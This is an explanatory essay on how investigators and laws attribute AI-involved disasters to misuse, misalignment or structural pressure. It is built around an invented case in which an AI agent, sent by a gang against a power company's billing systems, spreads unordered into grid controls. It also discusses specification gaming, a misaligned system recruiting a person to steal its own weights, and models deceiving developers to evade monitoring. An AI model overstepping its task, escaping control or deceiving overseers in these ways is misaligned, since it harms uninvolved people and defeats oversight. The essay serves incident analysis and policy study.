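# Attributing an AI-involved disaster to misalignment, misuse or structural failure when causes overlap

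## What misalignment, misuse and structural failure mean, and why they overlap

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system is involved in a disaster, people tend to explain the harm in one of three ways. *Misuse* means a person deliberately used the system to do harm. *Misalignment* means the system caused harm because its learned goals or dispositions differed from what its developer or user intended. *Structural failure* means that conditions called structural factors, such as competitive pressure, weak regulation or the incentives inside an organisation, made a harmful decision more likely without any one actor intending harm.

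Misuse refers to a person's intent, misalignment to an AI system's disposition, and structural failure to the circumstances in which people make decisions. All three can therefore apply to the same event. The choice of label still matters because the remedies differ. Misuse calls for policing and limits on access, misalignment for retraining or withdrawing the model, and structural failure for regulation or agreements between competitors. A regulator who settles on one explanation too early will probably apply one remedy and leave the other problems unsolved.

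### The power-company case

In an invented case, an extortion gang gets hold of an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself over many steps. The gang tells it to break into a power company and disable the billing computers, planning to charge the company for getting them back. The agent does this, but then spreads, without being told to, into the systems that control the electricity supply, and a region loses power. The agent's developer had skipped a test for this sort of overreach before releasing it, because a rival was about to release a competing product.

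Three investigations would reach different findings, all of them correct. Detectives would find an extortion attempt, which is the gang's misuse (M). Engineers reading the agent's logs would find that it had spread without being told to (A). A parliamentary committee questioning the developer's staff would find that a competitor's launch had set the release date, which created the pressure behind the skipped test (P).

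### From two categories to three

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the field mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, such as making a fake video to cause political disruption. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. They objected that both terms direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, when the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

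They proposed a structural perspective to complement the older pair. It covers two kinds of effect. First, AI can change the situation in which people act. For example, if better data processing lets one state track another's missile submarines, the second state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even though no AI system has failed and nobody has misused one. Second, the situation can change how people build and use AI. Their example is the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and they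 felt they had to impress.

This argument contains two claims. The weaker is that incentives made the engineers' choice more likely. The stronger is that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber crash is good evidence for the weaker claim but poor evidence for the stronger one, at least for that one death, because an engineer who left the brake on would probably have saved the pedestrian. The stronger claim seems much more plausible when applied to a whole industry of hurried engineers.

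Later schemes differ in which of these claims, if either, they keep. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, sets out four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It writes the stronger claim into its definition, counting a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility and treats competitive pressure separately, as an "amplifier" of every category. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition of an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, again has three headings: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

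The power-company case is a fair test of these schemes, and the awkward item is the skipped test.

| Scheme | Headings | What the structural or systemic heading covers | Where the skipped test falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, and a structural perspective on both | How AI shapes incentives, and how incentives shape AI | Under structure, as a cause behind an accident |
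| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Harm that no change to a single person or system would have prevented | Not under structure, if running the test would have been enough |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Effects of building AI into society, such as concentrated power | Outside the headings, as an amplifier |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunctions, systemic risks | Effects of widespread deployment, such as those on jobs and human autonomy | Outside the headings, as an obstacle to risk management |

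Three of the four schemes have a clear place for the gang and the agent, but no main heading for the rival's launch. DeepMind's researchers grouped risks by the kind of safeguard each needs, and a heading for competitors would be of little use to a developer writing safeguards. But an investigator who uses such a scheme as a list of causes will produce a finding that hardly mentions competition. The word "systemic" can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the mechanism.

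None of these schemes requires assigning each event to a single category. Shah and colleagues state that theirs "is not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same warning about their three headings. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several factors, and describe how one can contribute to another. For example, a saboteur can make a model misaligned by corrupting its training, and competition can lead developers to rush the release of a misaligned model.

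People still use the older distinction between misalignment and misuse in ordinary speech. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains into which a new United Nations panel divided its findings. These are subjects, such as economic implications and human rights, rather than causes. But in the accompanying press release, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned of catastrophic harm by AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, made the structural point that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

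### Misbehaviour and misalignment

In the power-company case, A stands for something the agent did, but the reason is still open. *Misbehaviour* means an AI system doing something that its users and developer did not authorise, whatever the explanation. Misalignment is one explanation of misbehaviour.

The attack on the billing computers was misuse rather than misbehaviour in this sense, because the gang ordered it, even though the developer would never have approved it. The spread into the supply systems was misbehaviour, because neither the gang nor the developer had asked for it. There are at least two possible explanations for the spread. Training may have left the agent with a disposition to take over every machine within reach, or the company's own network records may have listed the supply controllers as billing servers, and the agent followed them.

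To tell such stories apart, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish *intrinsic* from *extrinsic* reasons for harm. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is present in the system or its training process, so the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings, where the system had no information about it, and harm that follows from one is a mistake. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.

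On this test, the blackout caused by the mislabelled network records is a mistake, and the one caused by the disposition to take over machines is misalignment, though the two could look identical from outside.

The test also counts systems that aren't scheming as misaligned, such as a loan-approval system that has learned a bias against minority applicants. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. In specification gaming, training rewards the wrong thing. If the developer had trained the power-company agent on security exercises and scored it by the number of machines it entered, with no penalty for machines outside the task, its spread would be specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are consistent with both the right goal and a wrong one, and the system learns the wrong one. If the agent's practice networks had contained only the target, it might have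 learned to take the whole network when the developer meant only the target, and nothing in training would have shown the difference.

An analyst can therefore be sure of the conduct (A) but quite unsure whether misalignment explains it. In public arguments about "rogue" systems, people often treat evidence of the conduct as proof of misalignment.

Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse, which makes it harder to treat the two as separate categories. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this trade-off. The power-company case is a small-scale example. An agent that followed its user's wishes perfectly would have stopped at the billing computers, which would have prevented the blackout but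 given the gang a better tool for extortion.

### Whether "structural" names a category

Misuse can be blamed on a person and misalignment on an AI system, but structural failure leaves no single person or system to blame. Researchers have disagreed about whether it belongs in the same list as the other two, and some would rather drop the list altogether. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) treats structural risk as a separate class and divides it into structural causes, causes in the AI systems themselves, and feedback loops.

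In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues against dividing AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, but the argument also applies to smaller disasters. He holds that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the system, some of whom almost certainly knew better. Calling it misuse suggests that they set out to do evil and the technology did what they wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves, and neither word describes that. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, as with climate change.

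Much of the comment thread under Krueger's post is about the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that in engineering it normally means a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Steven Byrnes pointed out that an American president set up a commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor, and that its report assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu countered that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that no one is at fault. This part of the disagreement seems to be about what the word suggests to different people.

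Rohin Shah, later first author on DeepMind's scheme, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no person or company did wrong. Krueger granted the point but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when incentives will keep pushing them to take less. Both points seem right. In the power-company case, "the race made us do it" is a convenient excuse for the developer, but it may also be true.

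Byrnes also asked how, without the words "accident" and "misuse", anyone could distinguish an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes from one that kills people because its operators wanted it to. He said newcomers keep assuming that warnings about AI refer to the second kind. Rob Bensinger proposed that if someone tries to become a dictator and fails to align the AI, the result should count as an accident, since it hardly matters what a person wanted from a system he could not control. That rule is sensible for a forecaster, but an investigator who applied it to the power company case would classify the blackout as an accident and overlook the gang's role. Byrnes ended by agreeing that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy, because a war between two countries could kill everyone even if each side's AI systems did what its generals wanted.

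Krueger's post recommends a primer that undercuts his estimate that the large majority of AI risk is structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, not a fixed list of risks. Structural causes contributed both to the Uber crash, which was also partly an accident, and to the spread of language models to people who produce propaganda with them, which is also misuse. If every risk can have a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone say in a footnote that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

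They do not take the argument all the way. Some of their examples involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as competent firms handing more and more control to AI systems because they could not otherwise stay in business. "Structural" works tolerably well as a category for those cases. In a later comment, Clarke went further and called the sorting rather unnecessary. Clarke wrote that things can go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, often a "complicated mixture of all three", and that nobody knows what it would mean to say a failure was "mostly" due to one of them.

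Clarke and Whittlestone have the better argument for anyone judging a particular disaster. They replace the bad question with two usable ones: how important were structural causes to this risk, and how much would a change in incentives have reduced it? Both can be answered, at least in principle, and they leave room for Krueger's real concern, which was negligence. Another comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the grades that lawyers use between full intent and pure accident: a side effect the actor knew would follow, knew might follow, or should have known might follow. The developer that skipped its test still falls somewhere on this scale, even though it had a rival.

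### Three causes of one blackout

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the disaster would not have happened. An investigator can test for one by imagining the factor absent, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and judging whether the disaster would still have happened.

The power stays on if either M or A is absent. Without M, the gang gives no order and the agent never enters the company's network. Without A, the agent disables the billing computers and stops, so the company faces a week of disruption and may pay a ransom.

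P takes longer to check, because pressure works through other people's decisions. If the rival had not been about to release, the disaster would have been avoided only if the developer had run the test, the test had revealed the overreach, the developer had repaired the agent or held it back, and the gang had failed to find another company's agent with the same fault. Any of these conditions might not hold, so an analyst would want evidence for each. If they all do, P is a but-for cause as much as the gang's order was. This is true even if other developers under the same pressure ran their tests, because a but-for cause need not compel anyone.

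A *contributing cause* is any factor that passes a stated test of causation, such as the but-for test. A disaster usually has several. The test has to be stated because the but-for test has known faults. It counts far too many factors as causes, including the invention of the computer, so investigators must still choose which ones are worth reporting. It can also miss causes. If two gangs had each sent an agent with the same fault on the same night, neither gang's order would pass the test, though it would be absurd to say that neither contributed.

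On the facts as told, and if the links behind P hold, all three labels are true of the blackout, but in different ways. Misuse was a cause, but the gang did not intend a blackout, and a finding of misuse that left this out would mislead a court. The agent's spread was a cause, but whether misalignment was also one depends on an explanation that nobody has yet established. The pressure was a cause only through the agent, by bringing a faulty system to market, so removing P also removes A. Because removing any one of the three would have prevented the whole blackout, the but-for test gives no basis for attributing a third of it to each.

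## Choosing categories and filing the first report

An investigator usually has to choose categories before most of the evidence is in, and the right categories depend on how people will use the findings.

In the power-company case, an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs a list of everything that someone could change. The list would include the skipped test, but also the link between the billing and supply networks, which M, A and P leave out. A court needs to know which people and companies were involved and what each of them knew, because it cannot fine the agent. A statistician needs a few categories that different coders will apply consistently from year to year, and will give up detail to get them. Someone who funds safety research wants to know why the agent spread, since a learned disposition and a set of mislabelled network records call for different research.

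One report often has to serve several of these uses. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the purposes of the European Union's incident reports: early warning for authorities, accountability for suppliers, prompt correction and transparency. A single set of categories is unlikely to serve all of these purposes well. It is safer to describe what happened in plain words before attaching labels, so that someone with another purpose can relabel the same facts.

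### One label or several

The simplest register gives each incident one label, so the totals add up to 100% and the chart is easy to read. But when several labels are true, the one recorded depends on the coder's rule for choosing between them, and a year of records could reflect that rule more than the incidents. For the blackout, a rule that picks the worst intention gives misuse, one that picks the last thing to go wrong gives misbehaviour, and one that picks whatever a regulator could most easily change probably gives a structural factor.

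Multi-label coding means recording every category that applies, so the blackout gets all three. The percentages for each category can then add up to more than 100%. If a regulator held ten incident files, with misuse in seven, misbehaviour in six and a structural factor in five, the ten files would carry 18 labels, and the percentages would total 180%. This is only a problem if someone presents them in a pie chart, where the slices have to add up to 100%.

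A more serious problem is that nothing discourages coders from adding extra labels. Almost every AI company has competitors, so a generous coder could tick "structural" in almost every case. Coders can avoid this by reserving the label for contributing causes and using a separate box for factors that were present but that nobody has shown to matter. Even then, a list of labels doesn't show how the factors were connected. In the power-company case, for example, ticking three labels would not show that the pressure acted only through the agent.

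The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, is a working example of multi-label coding. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a scheme for it with three lists: what the system was for, what methods its makers used, and what technical causes led to the failure. The coders work mostly from public reports, which usually make the system's purpose clear but seldom explain the technology. So they start with the purpose, look up earlier incidents involving systems with that purpose, and use those and their own expertise to infer the likely methods. They then infer the likely causes of failure in the same way. They link each label to passages in the reports, explain it in a comment, and mark it "known" or "potential".

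In the first 41 incidents, the coders recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked 51% of all their labels, including those for purposes and methods, as "potential". Most registers would be better if they marked uncertainty this openly. Borrowing from earlier incidents is a sensible way to fill a gap in one file, but it means the labels are no longer independent of each other. If the first few coders decide that translation systems fail because of biased data, later translation failures will tend to inherit that label, and a count of the labels will overstate the evidence that biased data is the cause.

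The scheme also covers only technical causes. For the blackout, a coder could enter a flaw in the agent's training and misleading network records, marking both "potential", but could not list the gang or the rival's launch as causes. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that incidents usually have many kinds of cause, and planned to add the perspectives of people who work on ethics and AI governance. The current scheme suits an engineer or a research funder much better than a court.

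### Separate scales for who, why and when

Another approach drops labels like "misuse" and codes their ingredients. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 earlier classifications and placed each on three scales:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
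- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each scale also has an "other" value. The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it, without adding an interpretation.

The collection attributes 41% of its risks to AI systems, 39% to humans and 20% to "other". These figures describe what researchers have written about, not shares of actual harm. Competition between developers, for example, accounts for 1% of the risks in the collection, though 21% of the documents mention it.

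To use the scales on an incident, the analyst first has to decide what to code, and giving each factor its own row is much better than giving the whole blackout one row. With a single row, the entity is both human and AI, so the analyst has to code it as "other". That value covers both risks with some other cause and risks whose cause is ambiguous, so a blackout caused by the market would get the same code as one whose cause is unclear. Intent also has to be coded as "other", which leaves a row that contains almost no information.

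The gang's order is then human, intentional and post-deployment. The agent's spread is AI and post-deployment, but its intent depends on what explains it. Slattery and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and they do not limit goals to humans. The spread was therefore intentional if a learned disposition explains it, and unintentional if the mislabelled records do. An analyst who writes "AI, intentional" on the first day has decided that the agent was misaligned. The right entry for intent is "other" until somebody has established the explanation.

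The skipped test counts as human and pre-deployment. It also counts as unintentional, because nobody at the developer expected a blackout. This puts a manager who knew the risk and took it in the same category as one who made an innocent mistake. That may be acceptable for statistics, but it would be useless for deciding liability, where the difference between the two managers could settle the case.

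Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, into 24 subdomains. The gang's attack belongs under cyberattacks, or perhaps under fraud and manipulation, which includes blackmail. The spread belongs under AI pursuing its own goals if the agent was misaligned, and perhaps under lack of robustness if it was misled. The rival's launch belongs under competitive dynamics, so this list has a category that fits P, which the three scales lack.

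More scales do not necessarily help with structural factors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

- **Intent:** intentional or not.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted.
- **Entity:** human, AI or a combination.
- **Polarity:** one agent or several interacting.
- **Linearity:** a direct causal chain, or one with feedback loops and cascades.
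- **Reach:** whether the harm extends to outsiders.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a first effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin attaches remedies to the values, such as identity checks on customers for intentional harm, which makes the scheme handy for prevention.

Chin notes that people often describe risks with non-linear pathways as structural. But the pressure in the power-company case led step by step from the rival's launch to a release date, a skipped test and then a faulty product. It would count as linear under this scheme, so an analyst looking for structural causes under "non-linear" would miss it.

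Copying the values for a general class of risk onto a particular event carries a similar risk. Chin codes cyber offence as a harm whose reach is internal, meaning it mainly affects those directly involved. That fits the attack on the billing computers, but the blackout hit households that had nothing to do with the gang, the company's computers or the agent.

| Scheme | Gang's order | Agent's spread | Rival's launch and skipped test |
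|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Misuse, if the rule picks the worst intention | Misbehaviour, if the rule picks the last thing to go wrong | Structural factor, if the rule picks what a regulator can most easily change |
| Multi-label coding | Misuse | Misbehaviour, with misalignment unconfirmed | Structural factor |
| Pittaras and McGregor | No place among the causes | Technical causes, marked "potential" | No place among the causes |
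| Slattery and colleagues, three scales | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, intent "other", post-deployment | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, by subject | Cyberattacks, or fraud and manipulation | AI pursuing its own goals, or lack of robustness | Competitive dynamics |
| Chin | Intentional, competent, humans and AI combined | Intent and competency unsettled, AI | Unintentional, human, linear |

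For most investigations, the best starting point seems to be multi-label coding, with a separate row for each factor. Investigators can then add scales for who acted, why and when as columns. This keeps detail that a single label would lose, and a statistician can still reduce the rows to one label later, using a published rule.

### Whether two coders would agree

Disagreement between coders limits the usefulness of any of these schemes. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two coders label the same way, but this can be very misleading when a label is rare.

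Suppose two analysts each read 100 incident files and mark those in which competitive pressure was a cause. Each marks ten, but only two files are on both lists. They also agree that 82 files show no such cause, so they agree on 84 of the 100. Two people who each marked ten files at random would agree on about 82. The usual correction for this, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible. Here that is (84 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these two analysts have hardly any shared idea of what competitive pressure looks like.

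Pittaras and McGregor suggest that later releases of their data could require a minimum level of agreement between coders, but they don't report how closely coders agreed on the first 41 incidents. A reader should therefore be wary of conclusions based on small differences between their categories.

Even one person can find it hard to code consistently. Chin codes six risks on the seven scales twice, once in the text and once in a summary table, and the two versions match on 40 of the 42 values. Both mismatches concern gradual loss of control, whose competency and order are "variable" in the text but "competent" and "first-order" in the table. This may just be an editing slip, and it doesn't show how well two strangers would agree. But Chin invented the scheme and was coding broad types of risk, which should be easier than coding a disputed event from incomplete logs.

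A register that publishes counts of causes should have two people separately code a sample of files, and should publish their agreement (kappa) for each label. An average over all labels could hide poor agreement on structural factors if agreement on easier labels is high. The European Commission wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD's Common Reporting Framework, but a shared form makes national figures comparable only if officials in different countries fill it in the same way.

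### What California and New York require

Developers often have to file a report long before anyone has classified the incident, and reporting laws describe causes in their own terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

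The statute, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, storage or release, will "materially contribute" to a great loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

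- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It also excludes information that was already publicly available in similar form, and lawful activity of the federal government.

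Developers must report any *critical safety incident*, which means one of four things: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or bodily injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

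The power-company blackout doesn't fit this wording well. If the gang's members watched the agent and approved each step, the attack on the billing computers was not a cyberattack without human oversight, however much damage it did. The attack's spread fits better because nobody ordered it, but an agent that followed mislabelled records was hardly evading anyone's control.

The explanation can also decide whether the developer has to report at all. Suppose one patient died when a hospital lost power. If the spread was a loss of control, that one death is enough to require a report. If not, the developer may have nothing to report unless more than 50 people are harmed or losses exceed $1 billion. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control" or "materially contribute", so the developer at first has to judge for itself whether they apply.

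The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a finding on cause. A developer can hardly explain why an incident qualifies without saying what the model did, so the report will include some causal reasoning. But a complete report on the blackout could leave out the skipped test and the rival's launch.

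The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to file the first report. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but does not have to.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so summaries of the first version are out of date. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the exclusion for models that did not materially contribute to the harm. It requires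 the same four items in a report as California does.

The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second trigger, a developer could delay its report by putting off that determination. In California, a developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it knows that its model materially contributed.

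If the developer of the power-company agent has enough facts for a reasonable belief on Monday morning, its New York report is due on Thursday morning. By then its engineers may have read the logs, but they probably won't know why the agent spread.

New York's Act also preserves a developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. The developer could name both the gang and the power company's records, and might be right about both. In lawsuits, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 rules out one such argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under New York's Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, so the state could act on the skipped test if that framework promised it.

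Both states exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Unless officials go beyond the four required items, those summaries will show how many incidents occurred but will not reliably show what caused them.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has wider causal wording. According to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *Incident reporting*, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect causation is enough even when a human made the final decision. If the agent had stopped at the billing computers and frightened staff had then shut down the supply by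 hand, a death in the resulting blackout could still count.

The supplier of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives the outer limit as 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident. Standard Intelligence lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier could dispute the two-day limit for a blackout that engineers repair within a week, because the disruption might not be "irreversible".

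The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the supplier may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Reporting in two stages is better than allowing an optional amendment, because the second report is planned.

| Law | Causal wording | Time limit for the first report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophic loss, or loss of control must cause death or injury | 15 days from discovery | January 2026 |
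| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The incident "directly or indirectly" results in harm | 15 days from awareness, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | Probably December 2027 in practice |

The European incident rule was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties on many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those on AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Since the incident rule binds only suppliers of high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before those dates.

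The power-company agent might never come under that rule. AI used in critical infrastructure is on the high-risk list, but this developer sold a general tool, and a gang used it against a power company. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models are more likely to apply. The National Law Review notes that these duties include reporting and that the amendment did not delay them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, the EU's AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

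A code of practice sets out how developers of such models can meet their duties. According to Chin, it names four dangers: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The blackout involves both cyber offence and loss of control. The code also describes risk modelling, in which a developer specifies the ways a model could lead to such harm. These risk models could be valuable evidence after a disaster. If the developer had written down before release that its agent might spread from a target into neighbouring networks, it would have much less excuse for not testing for that.

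Companies and officials are still working out when a report is required. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes an OpenAI filing that the Act may not have required. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What to put in the first report

A developer can meet the American requirements without naming a cause, and its lawyers may well advise against naming one. Officials can pass the report to other parts of government, and an early admission could hurt the developer. Early diagnoses are also often wrong, so a developer can have an honest reason to leave the cause out. Anthropic, for example, has had to revise one of its own diagnoses.

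If the developer doesn't state a cause, readers may infer one from whatever is on file, and if the only plain statement there describes a gang attacking a power company, most will conclude that the cause was misuse. It is better for the developer to give a provisional cause for each factor, say how confident it is, and set a date for revising it. California and New York law allow this. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

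Percentages are better than words for stating confidence. The label "potential" in the AI Incident Database can cover anything from a fair guess to near certainty. If a developer gives percentages, a regulator can check over many reports whether about 80% of the claims the developer made at 80% confidence were right. The report should also give separate confidence figures for what the agent did and for why it did it.

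On the third day after the blackout, the developer might report 99% confidence that a user ordered the attack on the billing computers, and 95% confidence that the agent entered the supply systems without orders. It might assign a 40% probability that the agent did so because of a disposition from training, 40% that it did so because of mislabelled network records, and 20% that there was some other reason. It would state as fact that it had skipped the overreach test, and report 60% confidence that the rival's launch was a reason for skipping it, pending interviews with the staff who set the release date. It would promise a revised report within 30 days, or sooner if its engineers finish re-running the agent with corrected network records.

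## Finding out what the AI system itself contributed

The developer's first report on the blackout did not establish whether the agent entered the supply systems because of a disposition it acquired in training or because network records were mislabelled. To find out, investigators have to preserve records of what the agent saw and did. They can then test each explanation, usually by running the agent again with something changed.

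### What to collect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts "human factors" methods, which investigators in fields such as aviation use to trace an accident from one person's error back to the organisation around them. The paper sorts the causes of an AI incident into three groups. *System factors* are present in every job the agent does, and include its training, its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to one job, and include how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent noticed or understood things, chose what to do or carried it out. The paper uses this term without assuming that agents have human-like minds.

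The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce that error. An agent that mistook the supply controllers for billing servers made an error of understanding, while one that recognised the controllers and accessed them anyway made an error of decision-making, which is much closer to misalignment. The most valuable evidence helps investigators distinguish between these two errors.

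| Evidence | What it can show | In the power-company case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the developer and the user | What anyone asked for | The gang's order covered only the billing computers |
| Permissions and tool records | What the agent could reach, and how it got access | Whether the supply systems were open to it or it broke in |
| Information the agent received | Whether anything misled it | Records that listed supply controllers as billing servers |
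| Chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers | How the agent described its situation and its plan | Whether it identified the controllers before entering them |
| Model version, settings and change logs | Whether an update introduced the fault, and how to re-run the agent | Whether an earlier version also spread |

Logs can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing. An investigator should therefore ask on the first day for the logs and the exact model to be preserved. If the developer deletes a faulty model after a disaster, investigators lose the best means of finding out what was wrong with it.

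### Who acted, and why

In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) give each incident two ratings. *Actor attribution* is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. *Causal-explanation confidence* is their confidence in the stated reason, which they rate high only if there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They coded 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026 and grouped them into 16 entries.

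| Rating | Entries, for whether an agent acted | Entries, for why it acted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High for some incidents, medium for others | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The only explanation rated with high confidence comes from economic experiments on pricing software, where researchers could compare conditions. Confidence in the reason is low for eight of the 16 entries, but for six of those eight, confidence that an agent acted is high.

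The ratings probably make it look easier to tell who acted than it will be after a crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid left out incidents in which a human directed the misuse, and they could only code what somebody had disclosed. In the power-company case, a gang member might have typed some of the commands himself, and investigators would have to separate his actions from the agent's before asking about the agent's reasons. The ratings include one incident with this difficulty, in which an agent with an anonymous human operator published a post attacking a software maintainer. That incident is rated low on both scales.

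### Telling the explanations apart

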